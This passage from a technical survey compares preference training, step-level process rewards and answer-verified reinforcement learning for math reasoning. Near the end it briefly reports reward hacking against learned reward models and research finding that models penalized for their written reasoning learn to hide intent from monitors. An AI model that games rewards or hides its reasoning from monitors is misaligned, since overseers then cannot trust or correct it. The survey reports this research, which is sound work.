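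Viano and colleagues also prove that accurate ratings speed up learning. Their error bound grows only polynomially with the range of the rewards, while the known bound for DPO grows exponentially. With poor ratings, a suitable setting for how much to rely on them still gives a bound no worse than DPO's. When they swapped the two ratings in up to 30% of pairs, a related method, RDPO, got worse quickly if tuned to rely heavily on the ratings, but hardly changed if tuned to rely on them less. These tests used chat benchmarks, but CU-DPO's eight scores per problem would fit either loss.

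### Results on mathematics

The table shows percent accuracy for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning that it learned from the larger model's solutions.

| Training | DeepMath | HARDMath2 | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2 | 42.1 | 38.5 |
| DPO with binary labels | 65.3 | 43.2 | 39.4 |
| Step-DPO | 66.8 | 44.3 | 40.1 |
| CU-DPO, first phase only | 66.1 | 43.7 | 37.8 |
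| CU-DPO, both phases | 69.8 | 48.7 | 44.2 |
| CU-DPO, then Step-DPO | 71.9 | 51.2 | 46.3 |

CU-DPO beat Step-DPO on all three datasets for each of seven base models, and its scores varied by about half a point at most between training runs. The comparison is not quite even, because Step-DPO's pairs came from one solution per problem and CU-DPO's came from eight, plus repairs. Combining the two methods improved scores further, which suggests that they correct partly different faults.

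On DeepMath, CU-DPO also did slightly better than sampling eight solutions from the untrained model and taking the most common answer. This majority vote reached 68.9% and used eight times as much compute per problem. It did better than CU-DPO on GSM8K, which was not in the training data.

Mohsin and colleagues conclude that choosing the right strategy is the main bottleneck, but their own ablation suggests otherwise. After the first phase, this model picked the judge's preferred strategy 76% of the time, up from 44%, but its average accuracy rose by only 0.9 points and its accuracy on ProofNet fell. The second phase raised average accuracy by another 5 points. Most of the pairs in that phase compare different strategies, so it is hard to tell whether the gain came from better execution or better choices.

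They also trained on fractions of the second-phase data and measured the win rate on held-out comparisons:

| Share of the data | DPO with binary labels | CU-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 46.8 | 45.6 |
| 50% | 50.7 | 52.6 |
| 75% | 53.9 | 56.1 |
| 100% | 56.4 | 58.9 |

When both methods had a quarter of the data, binary labels did better than graded scores, and two other models showed the same pattern. Mohsin and colleagues suggest that discrete labels give stronger gradients when data are scarce, and that scores need more data to calibrate. But both methods train on discrete labels under the loss as stated, so the difference more likely comes from which pairs each one uses. Based on interpolation between the rows, CU-DPO needs about 78% of the data to match binary DPO trained on all of it, which is a useful but modest saving.

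### Correct solutions in second place

The first phase picks one of eight solutions as the winner and rejects the other seven, regardless of whether their answers are correct. On DeepMath and HARDMath2, 51% and 48% of the rejected solutions were correct, so about half of the first-phase pairs reject a correct solution. Only 69% and 66% of the winners were correct, so some pairs may prefer a wrong solution to a correct one.

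Suppose the judge in the two-fork model scores S at 0.90, H at 0.85 and W at 0.30. The first phase then trains on S over H and S over W. The table compares training on these pairs with Whitfill and Slocum's squared-error loss on the same scores. Each row has its own scale, so values can be compared only within a row.

| Training | S | H | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| CU-DPO, first phase | +1.20 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
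| Squared error, same two pairs | +0.39 | −0.12 | −0.40 |
| Squared error, all three pairs | +0.39 | +0.15 | −0.67 |

In the first row, training pushes the correct path H down exactly as much as the wrong path W. The scores contain enough information to avoid this. With the squared-error loss, H falls much less than W, and H rises once the data include the comparison of H with W.

Mohsin and colleagues defend the design by arguing that some strategies suit a problem better than others. To support this, they divided their 450 training problems by the gap between the highest and lowest of the eight scores. On the 263 problems where the gap exceeded 0.35, CU-DPO beat Step-DPO by 8.3 points, averaged over the models. On the other 187, where several strategies worked about equally well, it led by 2.4 points. CU-DPO had trained on these problems, which may inflate both leads, but the pattern fits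 their argument.

The defense works when one strategy is reliably more likely to succeed. With 5,000 people, adding 4,999 + 4,998 + ... + 1 term by term would be impractical, so a model should learn to multiply and halve instead. That reason to prefer H doesn't apply with ten people, and rejecting S only removes a method that works.

Telling these cases apart would take several solutions per strategy. CU-DPO has only one, so a strategy can win because of a single lucky sample. The judge's scores are also noisy. When Mohsin and colleagues had it score 200 solutions five times each, the scores for the same solution had a standard deviation of 0.087. The median score gap in the first-phase pairs from ProofNet was 0.086. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the judge would put two solutions whose true scores differ by that much in the wrong order about one time in four.

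Mohsin and colleagues interpret ProofNet's small gaps as a sign that several strategies are viable there, but the first phase still builds seven pairs for each ProofNet problem. Requiring a minimum gap would exclude the most doubtful pairs.

The judge's scores correlate at 0.85 with solution quality, measured by correct answers or, for proofs, by expert ratings. Four other models ranked the solutions similarly. These results support using the scores to separate good solutions from bad ones, but they are weaker support for ranking one correct solution above another, since different models can favor the same style.

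### How much a score is worth

Scores might still be worth collecting if each one carries much more information than a comparison. Mohsin and colleagues claim that ranking $K$ solutions takes on the order of $K^2 \log K$ comparisons but only $K$ scores. For eight solutions, they estimate about 24 comparisons for every score.

If comparisons contain no errors, ranking eight solutions takes far fewer of them than this suggests. There are 8! = 40,320 possible orders, and each comparison can at best halve the number that remain. Fifteen comparisons can distinguish only 32,768 orders, so the worst case requires at least 16, which the best sorting methods achieve. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) gives the general figure for sorting $n$ items as about $n \log_2 n$.

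Mohsin and colleagues' proof begins with the same counting argument and gets $K \log K$. The larger bound comes from a further assumption: that someone draws pairs at random, with repeats, until every possible pair has appeared. For eight solutions there are 28 pairs, and the expected number of draws is

$$28\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{28}\right) \approx 110$$

| How to rank eight solutions | Labels needed |
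|---|---|
| Random pairs until all 28 have appeared | 110 on average |
| Each pair once | 28 |
| Comparisons chosen one at a time | at most 16 |
| Scores | 8 |

Random selection is wasteful. Jamieson and Nowak show that finding a ranking from randomly chosen comparisons requires almost all pairs. Mohsin and colleagues concede that choosing comparisons well reduces the number to the order of $K \log K$, but say that in practice people collect labels in batches and can't wait for each result before choosing the next pair. A batch can still list each pair only once, however, and the advantage of scores is then 3.5 to 1. Against a good sorting method, it is 2 to 1.

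CU-DPO's first phase needs only the best of the eight solutions, not a full ranking. A knockout tournament finds it in seven comparisons, one fewer than the number of scores. In *Approximate Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, Heckel, Simchowitz and colleagues (2018) similarly argue that for larger sets, an approximate ranking is often adequate and can take far fewer comparisons than an exact one.

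These counts also leave out how scores and comparisons differ in effort and reliability when people provide them. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) describes seven experiments with 100 online workers each. Some workers gave a number for each item, and others said which of two items had the larger number. The researchers then converted the first group's numbers into comparisons. In all seven tasks, direct comparisons had fewer errors and took less time. For distances between cities, the error rate was 17% for comparisons and 46% for numbers, and the median times were 84 and 305 seconds. For rating advertising taglines, the error rates were closer, at 29% and 31%.

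A number still carries more information than a yes-or-no answer, so these error rates don't settle which label is better. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) shows that the error in estimated quality shrinks at the same rate for both kinds of label, apart from constant factors. Which label gives the smaller error depends on how noisy each one is, not on how many labels or items there are. This is evidence against scores having a general advantage that grows with $K$.

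Language models may differ from online workers. A model can score eight solutions in eight calls, while each comparison requires it to read two. Mohsin and colleagues measured the noise in their judge's scores but didn't compare it with the noise in direct comparisons by the same judge. Based on the 2014 experiments, Shah, Parekh and colleagues recommended running that test on a few items with known answers before choosing between scores and comparisons. In mathematics, the test would take little extra work because an answer check already shows which solutions reached the right result.

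## Scoring each step by itself

CU-DPO's judge can score S and H equally, but CU-DPO still trains on pairs in which one of them is the loser. Scoring each step separately avoids this. A person or a model reads a single step after its prefix and decides only whether that step is sound. Both steps of S pass, and so do both steps of H, so each path gets full marks. W's count of 90 ordered pairs passes, but its decision to stop there fails, so only the mistake is penalized.

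### Two early experiments

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared step labels with answer labels on GSM8K, using a 70-billion-parameter model. Annotators read the problem, the dataset's own solution and the model's solution, then marked the first major mistake, meaning a step that contained incorrect information or that a solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. Removing unreliable annotations left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

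They trained a process reward model on these labels. They also trained an outcome reward model, which learns to predict from each point in a solution whether the final answer will be right. Each model then helped select one of 96 solutions to every test problem.

The results include final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of right-answer solutions in which human annotators found a wrong step. In one such solution, the model correctly calculated how many face masks a man uses in two days, but wrote that "there are 2 days in a day".

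| How the policy learned | How a solution was selected | Final-answer error (%) | Trace error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Imitating worked solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Imitating worked solutions | Process reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Reinforcement on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Reinforcement on final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |

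Step labels reduced both error rates by less than a percentage point compared with answer labels. The difference in trace error is much smaller than the disagreement between annotators. The process reward model also had an advantage because its training began from the outcome reward model's parameters. The policy's training method affected trace error more than the choice of reward model did.

The outcome reward model also learned something about whether steps were correct. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels more often (85%) than with the answer labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing correct steps is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. They caution that the result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

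Six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found a clear advantage for step labels. They fine-tuned GPT-4 base models and used the harder MATH problems. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions. Labelers chose between three labels:

- **Neutral:** the step is correct, reasonable and easy to check, but makes no progress.
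- **Positive:** the step meets the same conditions and also moves towards the solution.
- **Negative:** any other step.

For most of the dataset, labelers stopped at the first negative step in a solution. Compared with a reliable answer check, their step labels therefore add only the position of the first mistake in a wrong solution. They add nothing for a correct solution, because every step passes.

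Lightman and colleagues gave labelers the correct final answer but no worked solution, to avoid biasing them towards one path. A labeler who had S as a reference might have marked H's opening as a mistake.

Lightman and colleagues mostly chose to label solutions that their current reward model rated highly but had wrong answers. As a result, only 14% of the labelled solutions reached the right answer, although 73% of the labelled steps were correct. If they had labelled only whole solutions, most of the correct steps would have been marked as part of a failed solution.

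"Let's Verify Step by Step" evaluated the reward models by best-of-n selection, in which a fixed model writes n solutions, the reward model picks the one it scores highest, and a program checks the answer. With 1,860 solutions per problem, the process reward model picked a solution with the correct answer for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting.

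These two reward models were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison with smaller models. They trained each small reward model on the same solutions but with a different kind of label, using their large process reward model in place of human labelers. The models trained on step labels were best at selecting solutions at every dataset size. Those trained on answer checking did worst, partly because answer checking counts a solution as correct even when it reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning.

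Scale probably explains much of the conflict between the two studies. PRM800K has about 80 times as many step labels as the earlier dataset. Lightman and colleagues' smaller experiments suggest that a few step labels work about as well as many answer labels, which is roughly the comparison Uesato and colleagues made. Difficulty may matter too, because most solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, so learning where a solution failed adds more than learning only that it failed.

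### Labels from completions

Human labels on this scale are expensive. *Math-Shepherd* replaced them with the completion procedure described earlier. Wang, Li and colleagues sampled 15 solutions per training problem from each of two models, which gave about 440,000 solutions after they removed duplicates. Another model, with 7 billion parameters, then completed every prefix eight times. A six-step solution therefore needs up to 48 completions. The process reward model learns from the resulting labels by minimizing

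$$L = -\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i) \,\big]$$

where $y_i$ is the label of step $i$ and $r_i$ is the predicted score. Each step has its own term, and no term compares two solutions. If every step of S and H has the label 1, the loss is lowest when all of them score 1.

Whether H gets those labels depends on whether the estimates are soft or hard. Suppose the two-fork policy writes the completions. It reaches the right answer half the time from the count of 90 ordered pairs, so the soft label for that step averages 0.5, while the first step of S gets 1. The hard label is 1 for both steps unless all eight completions from the count fail, which has a 1 in 256 chance. Wang, Li and colleagues used hard labels because they fit an ordinary language-model training setup. Hard labels also treat S and H as equals, but they mark a wrong step as correct whenever at least one completion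 recovers from it.

Wang, Li and colleagues tested the labels by having reward models select from 256 solutions per problem. For solutions from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the process reward model beat an outcome reward model by 1.4 points on GSM8K (93.2% against 91.8%) and 4.1 points on MATH (44.5% against 40.4%). They suggest that the gain is smaller on GSM8K because its solutions need fewer steps.

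A newer method, TIPS, needs no step labels for training. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model writes an analysis of a solution, marks each step as valid or invalid, and predicts whether the whole solution is correct. Training rewards only the prediction about the whole solution. TIPS relies on an effect like the one Uesato and colleagues observed. If checking the steps helps the model predict the outcome, training on outcomes should also improve its step labels.

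### From step scores to a solution score

Choosing among solutions requires combining each one's step scores into a single number, commonly the minimum, the product or the score of the last step. To compare these methods, suppose S is written with each addition shown separately, making nine steps. Suppose also that there is a new wrong path, E, which counts 10 × 10 = 100 ordered pairs, mistakenly including each person paired with themselves, and then halves that to get 50.

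| Path | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, in nine steps | 0.97 each | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| H | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| W | 0.95, 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| E | 0.20, 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

The product ranks S below H only because S has more steps. That does no harm here because both are correct. But if the reward model scored W's mistaken step 0.82, the product would rank W (0.78) above S (0.76), while the minimum would still rank S above W.

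The last-step score fails on E because halving a count of ordered pairs is a sound step, even when the count is wrong. It works better when a late score also reflects earlier mistakes, as in the labels of Uesato and colleagues, where every step after the first major mistake counts as incorrect.

The choice between minimum and product may matter little in practice. Lightman and colleagues selected a right answer for 78.2% of problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. When they counted neutral steps as negative, the product reached 77.4% and the minimum 77.8%. They used the product, though they note that it is slightly biased against longer solutions. Wang, Li and colleagues used the minimum.

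### Training on unpaired labels

Separate labels can also train the policy directly. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces pairs with single solutions labelled desirable or undesirable. Its name refers to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who studied how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. Let $r$ be the log of the ratio between a solution's probability under the policy and under the reference policy, and let $z$ be the KL divergence between the two policies, which serves as the reference point. The value of a solution is

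$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta(r - z)\big) & \text{if desirable} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta(z - r)\big) & \text{if undesirable} \end{cases}$$

The loss is $\lambda_D - v$ for a desirable solution and $\lambda_U - v$ for an undesirable one, where the constants $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much each kind counts. Training reduces the loss by increasing $r$ for desirable solutions and decreasing $r$ for undesirable ones.

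The push is strongest when $r$ equals $z$ and weakens as $r$ moves away from $z$ in either direction. If $\beta(r-z)$ is 4 or −4, the push is only 7% of its maximum. A correct solution that has become very unlikely is therefore pushed up only weakly.

KTO determines how probability is divided between S and H, which answer-checked DPO pairs leave open. Suppose each path has its own parameter, $z$ is fixed, and S and H appear in the data in a 4:3 ratio, the same as under the reference policy. The loss is then lowest when W has zero probability and S and H keep their 4:3 ratio. If the data instead contain equal numbers of S and H, the loss is lowest when the probability is split almost evenly between them.

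Lin, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Step-KTO*, add a second loss of the same form for steps:

$$L_{\text{Step-KTO}} = L_{\text{KTO}} + L_{\text{step}}$$

In the step loss, $r$ is the log-ratio for one step given its prefix, $z$ is a step-level KL divergence, and each step has its own label. An answer check labels the solution, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model labels every step except the last. The model receives a reference solution, but its task is to judge whether each step is valid, even if it differs from the reference.

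The two-fork model shows what the step labels contribute. Suppose the policy writes ten solutions in its usual proportions, four of S and three each of H and W, and that each ends with a separate line for the answer. With equal weights, the first update changes the log-probabilities as follows, up to a common factor:

| Labels | S | H | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only (KTO) | +1.44 | +0.54 | −2.46 |
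| Steps only | 0 | +1.50 | −1.50 |
| Both (Step-KTO) | +1.44 | +2.04 | −3.96 |

Answer labels make S more likely and the count of 90 ordered pairs less likely, as GRPO does. Step labels mark both openings as correct. The policy samples each opening in proportion to its current probability, so the two increases cancel at the first fork. The policy changes only at the second fork, where it learns to halve the count more often, so every correct path keeps or gains probability.

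Lin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds, sampling eight solutions per problem in each round. They compared Step-KTO with KTO and with Pang and colleagues' iterative version of DPO. For the last column of the table, another language model looked for mistakes in MATH-500 solutions that had reached the right answer.

| Training | MATH-500 (%) | AMC 2023 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | Right answers with a faulty step (%) |
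|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 35.0 | 3.3 | 27.3 |
| Iterative DPO | 55.4 | 35.0 | 6.7 | not reported |
| KTO | 60.6 | 35.0 | 16.7 | 21.1 |
| Step-KTO | 63.2 | 47.5 | 16.7 | 19.9 |

Step labels added 2.6 points on MATH-500. The lead was larger on the AMC, an American school competition, but it amounted to only five of 40 problems, and Step-KTO had trailed KTO by four problems after the first round. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the lead on MATH-500 was 0.6 points.

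The last column is the most direct test of whether step labels improve reasoning, and it shows only modest evidence that they do. KTO, which uses no step labels, reduced the share of correct answers that contained a faulty step by 6.2 points. Step-KTO reduced it by only 1.2 points more.

After one round, Step-KTO scored 59.4% on MATH-500 and Step-DPO scored 56.8%. Step-KTO also needs less data preparation, because it does not require a correct replacement for every wrong step.

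### Reward models trained on comparisons

In *Advancing Process Verification for Large Language Models via Tree-Based Preference Learning*, He, Shen and colleagues (2024) argue for comparing steps rather than labeling each one separately. They point out that best-of-n selection requires a ranking, and a label of "correct" or "incorrect" cannot show which of two correct steps is better. They also expect comparisons to be less sensitive to noise, because a comparison is still right if errors shift two estimated step values without changing their order.

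Their method, Tree-PLV, grows a tree of partial solutions and always expands the candidate step with the highest estimated value. It pairs alternative steps after the same prefix if their values differ by at least 0.375. It then extends the better step to a right answer and the worse one to a wrong answer. The reward model learns from both complete solutions by minimizing

$$L = -\sum_{i=d}^{n} \log \sigma\big( r(x, y^+_{1:i}) - r(x, y^-_{1:i}) \big)$$

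where $d$ is the step at which the solutions diverge and $y_{1:i}$ is a solution up to step $i$. This is the Bradley-Terry loss applied to every prefix from that point on. When selecting a solution, Tree-PLV uses only the score at its end.

The two-fork policy would produce such a pair at its first fork, since starting the sum has value 1 and counting pairs has value 0.5. The reward model would then learn to score H's correct opening below S's. The search would also continue along the sum, so the data might never include H as a successful solution. Training with separate hard labels would instead give H's opening the full score.

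Tree-PLV nevertheless selected solutions well. The table shows percent accuracy when each method chose from 64 solutions per problem.

| Model that wrote the solutions | Test | Majority vote | Math-Shepherd | Tree-PLV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 67.6 | 74.9 | 82.8 |
| Mistral-7B | MATH-500 | 17.0 | 21.2 | 26.8 |
| WizardMath-7B | GSM8K | 88.9 | 89.2 | 90.1 |
| WizardMath-7B | MATH-500 | 38.8 | 39.8 | 40.2 |

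Tree-PLV's lead is large for a weak model and almost disappears for a stronger one. It may also come partly from the search that built the data. He et al. trained another reward model on pairs from Self-Explore, which branches at the first error. With Mistral-7B, that reward model reached 72.2% on GSM8K, below Math-Shepherd, so training on comparisons doesn't by itself explain Tree-PLV's results.

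Separate labels can also help a model decide when not to answer, which comparisons do not directly support. A comparison loss depends only on differences between scores, so the scores can rank solutions to one problem but do not show whether even the best one is likely to be right. With step labels, Uesato and colleagues set a minimum score below which the model declined to answer. When it skipped 30% of the problems, its error rate fell from 14.1% to 2.7% on the rest.

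### Step scores as rewards

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes new solutions and the reward model scores them. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a reward after every step. Its accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. With an outcome reward model instead, it reached 81.8% and 31.3%, about two points lower on each dataset.

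Uesato and colleagues found no such benefit. The final-answer error was 12.9% after training with a process reward model and 12.7% with an outcome reward model. In their survey of reward models, Liu and colleagues conclude that step scores often help with selection, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear.

Recent methods limit when step scores count. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, grade steps only in solutions that reach the right answer, so well-written steps can't compensate for a wrong answer. Their training has two stages. The first splits hard problems into sub-questions with checkable answers and gives partial credit for an unbroken run of right answers from the start. The second stage returns to the original problems and uses a language model to label each step as useful, mechanical, redundant, a reversal or an error. A wrong solution gets a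 reward of 0. A right one gets

$$Q = U \cdot \prod_k (1 - \lambda_k r_k) \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha \ln(N+1)}$$

Here $U$ is the share of useful steps, $r_k$ is the share of steps with undesirable label $k$, $\lambda_k$ is the penalty for that label, and $N$ is the number of steps. The last factor favors shorter solutions.

With this reward, training can again make a correct path less likely. Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$, the penalty for mechanical steps is 0.5, and the judge labels both of H's steps useful, but three of S's nine steps useful and six mechanical. H then gets 0.90 and S gets 0.18. GRPO compares each reward with the group average, which is 0.36 for a group of one S, one H and one W. S is below that average, so training makes it less likely even though all its steps are correct.

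The table shows an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average accuracy on four science and mathematics tests and its average response length in tokens. The columns correspond to two sets of training problems.

| Training | DAPO-Math: accuracy (%) | Tokens | Big-Math: accuracy (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on answers | 55.80 | 6,936 | 53.58 | 8,228 |
| First stage (sub-questions) | 65.86 | 6,948 | 62.36 | 6,245 |
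| Both stages | 66.35 | 5,815 | 64.79 | 5,994 |

Most of the improvement in accuracy comes from the sub-questions, which involve no step grading. Step grading adds 0.5 and 2.4 points and makes responses shorter. Labels for single steps seem to matter in that stage. When the judge instead gave each correct solution one overall grade, accuracy on DAPO-Math was 63.98%, lower than after the first stage alone.

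The second stage may also have narrowed the range of problems the model could solve with many attempts. On one half of the 2025 AIME, pass@128 fell from 93.3% after the first stage to 80.0% after the second, a loss of two problems out of 15. On the other half it fell by one problem, and on the 2024 AIME it did not change. Liu and colleagues attribute the larger drop to solutions becoming cleaner and shorter but somewhat less diverse.

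*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes Posterior GRPO, which applies the same condition to programming by rewarding good reasoning only when the final program is correct. For agents that use tools, *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) instead adds step rewards to the outcome reward. If all attempts in a group have the same outcome, their shared outcome reward cancels out and the step rewards determine which attempts become more likely. Even when every solution in a group is correct, training would then make some more likely and others less likely.

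*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses step scores under the opposite condition, only when every solution in a group is wrong, and its result is one of the strongest of 2026 for step scores in training. Ordinary GRPO gets no training signal from the answers in such a group because all the rewards are equal. These groups are common on hard problems. If a policy succeeds 5% of the time, 66% of its groups of eight will contain no right answer. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 45.6% of MATH problems gave no reward before training, and 39.9% still gave none after one pass through the data.

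When every solution in a group is wrong, VeriGate gives each step the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps in that solution. It then subtracts the group's average sum and divides by the standard deviation. Training makes steps with above-average sums more likely. If any solution in the group is right, VeriGate uses ordinary GRPO.

Agrawal and colleagues trained two models on MATH and tested them on six sets of reasoning problems. They report that average accuracy improved by about 20% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for the 7-billion-parameter one. The baselines included GRPO with rewards based only on answers and GRPO with step scores combined into one reward per solution.

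A group of one W and one E, with the step scores given earlier, shows both the benefit and a weakness:

| Path | Step | Score | Sum from this step on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | Count 90 ordered pairs | 0.95 | 1.25 | +1.00 |
| W | Stop at 90 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −1.63 |
| E | Count 100 ordered pairs | 0.20 | 1.10 | +0.59 |
| E | Halve 100 | 0.90 | 0.90 | +0.03 |

Training most strongly encourages W's correct count and most strongly discourages W's mistake, although neither path reaches the right answer. But it also makes E's mistaken count more likely, because that step's sum includes the high score of the next step. In general, sums of positive scores favor early steps because more steps follow them.

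VeriGate ignores step scores when a group contains a correct solution, so the scores can't rank S against H. But this also means they can't fix the older problem. In a group with S and W but no H, GRPO still discourages the count that H needs.

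## Rewarding the verified answer and leaving steps unscored

Leaving steps unscored avoids ranking S above H on the basis of their steps. When a program can check the final answer, every path that reaches the correct one can earn the same reward, without anyone comparing paths or judging each step. The best-known case for this approach is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on how it trained a reasoning model. DeepSeek rewarded correct final answers and did not constrain how the model reached them, because its developers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored.

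In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the policy writes solutions, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. For mathematics, the program compares the final answer with a known one. For programming, it compiles the code and runs tests. Developers need checkable problems, but not preference pairs or step labels.

### How GRPO scores a group

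Most of this work uses GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced in two versions. One gives each response a single reward for its outcome, and the other scores every step with a process reward model. DeepSeek-R1 uses the outcome version.

For each problem, the policy samples $G$ responses, which earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

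where std is the standard deviation. Suppose the policy writes eight solutions to the handshake problem: four of S, two of H and two of W. Six of the eight are right, so the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct sample gets an advantage of (1 − 0.75) / 0.433 = +0.58, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.75) / 0.433 = −1.73. A sample of H gets exactly as much as a sample of S.

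The size of each advantage depends on how many of the eight samples are right. If only one were right, it would get +2.65 and the seven wrong ones would get −0.38 each. If all eight were right or all eight were wrong, every advantage would be zero.

Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. GRPO then maximizes the average over the group of

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big)$$

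minus a KL penalty. Here $\rho_i$ is the ratio between the probability of the text under the current policy and its probability under the policy that sampled it. Training makes several updates from one batch of samples, so this ratio drifts away from 1. Clipping removes the incentive to push a response any further once the ratio has moved by more than $\varepsilon$ in the direction that the advantage favours.

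Adding up the advantages by step shows what the group of eight teaches:

| Step | Samples containing it | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Start the sum | 4 | +2.31 |
| Count 90 ordered pairs | 4 | −2.31 |
| Halve 90 | 2 | +1.15 |
| Stop at 90 | 2 | −3.46 |

Training therefore doesn't reinforce S and H equally, even though their samples get equal advantages. Counting ordered pairs is a correct step, but half of the samples that contain it fail. In the two-fork model, the first update raises the log-probability of both correct paths, S by 1.39 and H by 0.23, and lowers that of W by 2.08, up to a common factor. A later section covers how far the larger gain for S concentrates probability on one solution.

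### DeepSeek's reasons for dropping process reward models

DeepSeek first trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a base model that had not been fine-tuned on worked solutions. Each training step used 16 responses to each of 32 problems. The reward covered only correctness and format, which required the model to mark where its reasoning began and ended. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote over many samples reached 86.7%. The model's solutions grew longer and more often included checks of earlier work and attempts at another method, although no one had labelled the reasoning steps.

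This is strong evidence that a model can learn to reason well without step labels, but the result depended on a capable starting model. DeepSeek's earlier trials with 7-billion- and 16-billion-parameter models brought no meaningful improvement on the AIME. Because its reasoning was unconstrained, R1-Zero also produced solutions that were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the final DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance.

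DeepSeek also tried process reward models and gives three reasons for abandoning them:

- It is hard to define what counts as a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to decide whether a step is correct. Labels from models may be unsatisfactory, and labels from people don't scale.
- A learned reward model leads to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without doing better work. Retraining the reward model to prevent this takes more computation and complicates the process.

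DeepSeek gives no figures for the attempt, so it is hard to tell how large these problems were. The company cautions that its failures do not show that such methods can't work, and grants that process reward models are good at picking the best of several finished responses. But it says that in large-scale reinforcement learning, their benefit was small compared with the extra computation.

Agrawal and colleagues provide independent support for the third reason. When they combined step scores into one reward per solution and trained on it directly, the reward model's scores rose while the share of correct answers stayed flat. Their own method, VeriGate, avoids much of this problem by using step scores only when every answer in a group is wrong, so the objection applies most strongly to training that replaces the answer check with step scores.

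DeepSeek had no more success with Monte Carlo tree search. Text offers far more possible continuations than a board game, and the company found it difficult to train a value model accurate enough to guide the search. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) reports that, at inference time, tree search guided by a process reward model did no better than best-of-n selection despite using much more compute. The reward model also became less reliable deeper into a solution.

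Leaving steps unscored can also help oversight, because people and monitoring systems read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI warned in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) that a model penalized for what it writes in its reasoning can learn to hide its intent and keep misbehaving.

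### Process rewards that failed on deductive reasoning

Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) report the broadest negative result of that year in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*. They trained three Qwen models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters and built two sets of problems. One gives linear equations as sentences about food prices and asks for the price of one dish. The other gives rules about events and asks whether a conclusion follows. In about half the problems, a missing or altered premise makes the question unanswerable, and the model should recognize this.

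They varied three things about the process rewards:

- **Where steps begin and end:** at sentence boundaries, at line breaks or at explicit tags.
- **How the rewards combine:** the outcome reward went only to the tokens of the final answer while the reasoning had its own reward, or the reasoning got a weighted mix of both.
- **Who or what scores a step:** a language model, a rule that checked intermediate values, or a measure based on the model's uncertainty.

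None of these designs gave a useful signal for any of the three models on either dataset. Liu, Dhole and colleagues add that a plausible reward for the equations was quite different from one for the logic problems, so each new type of task would need its own design. Like DeepSeek, they give no figures for the failed attempts.

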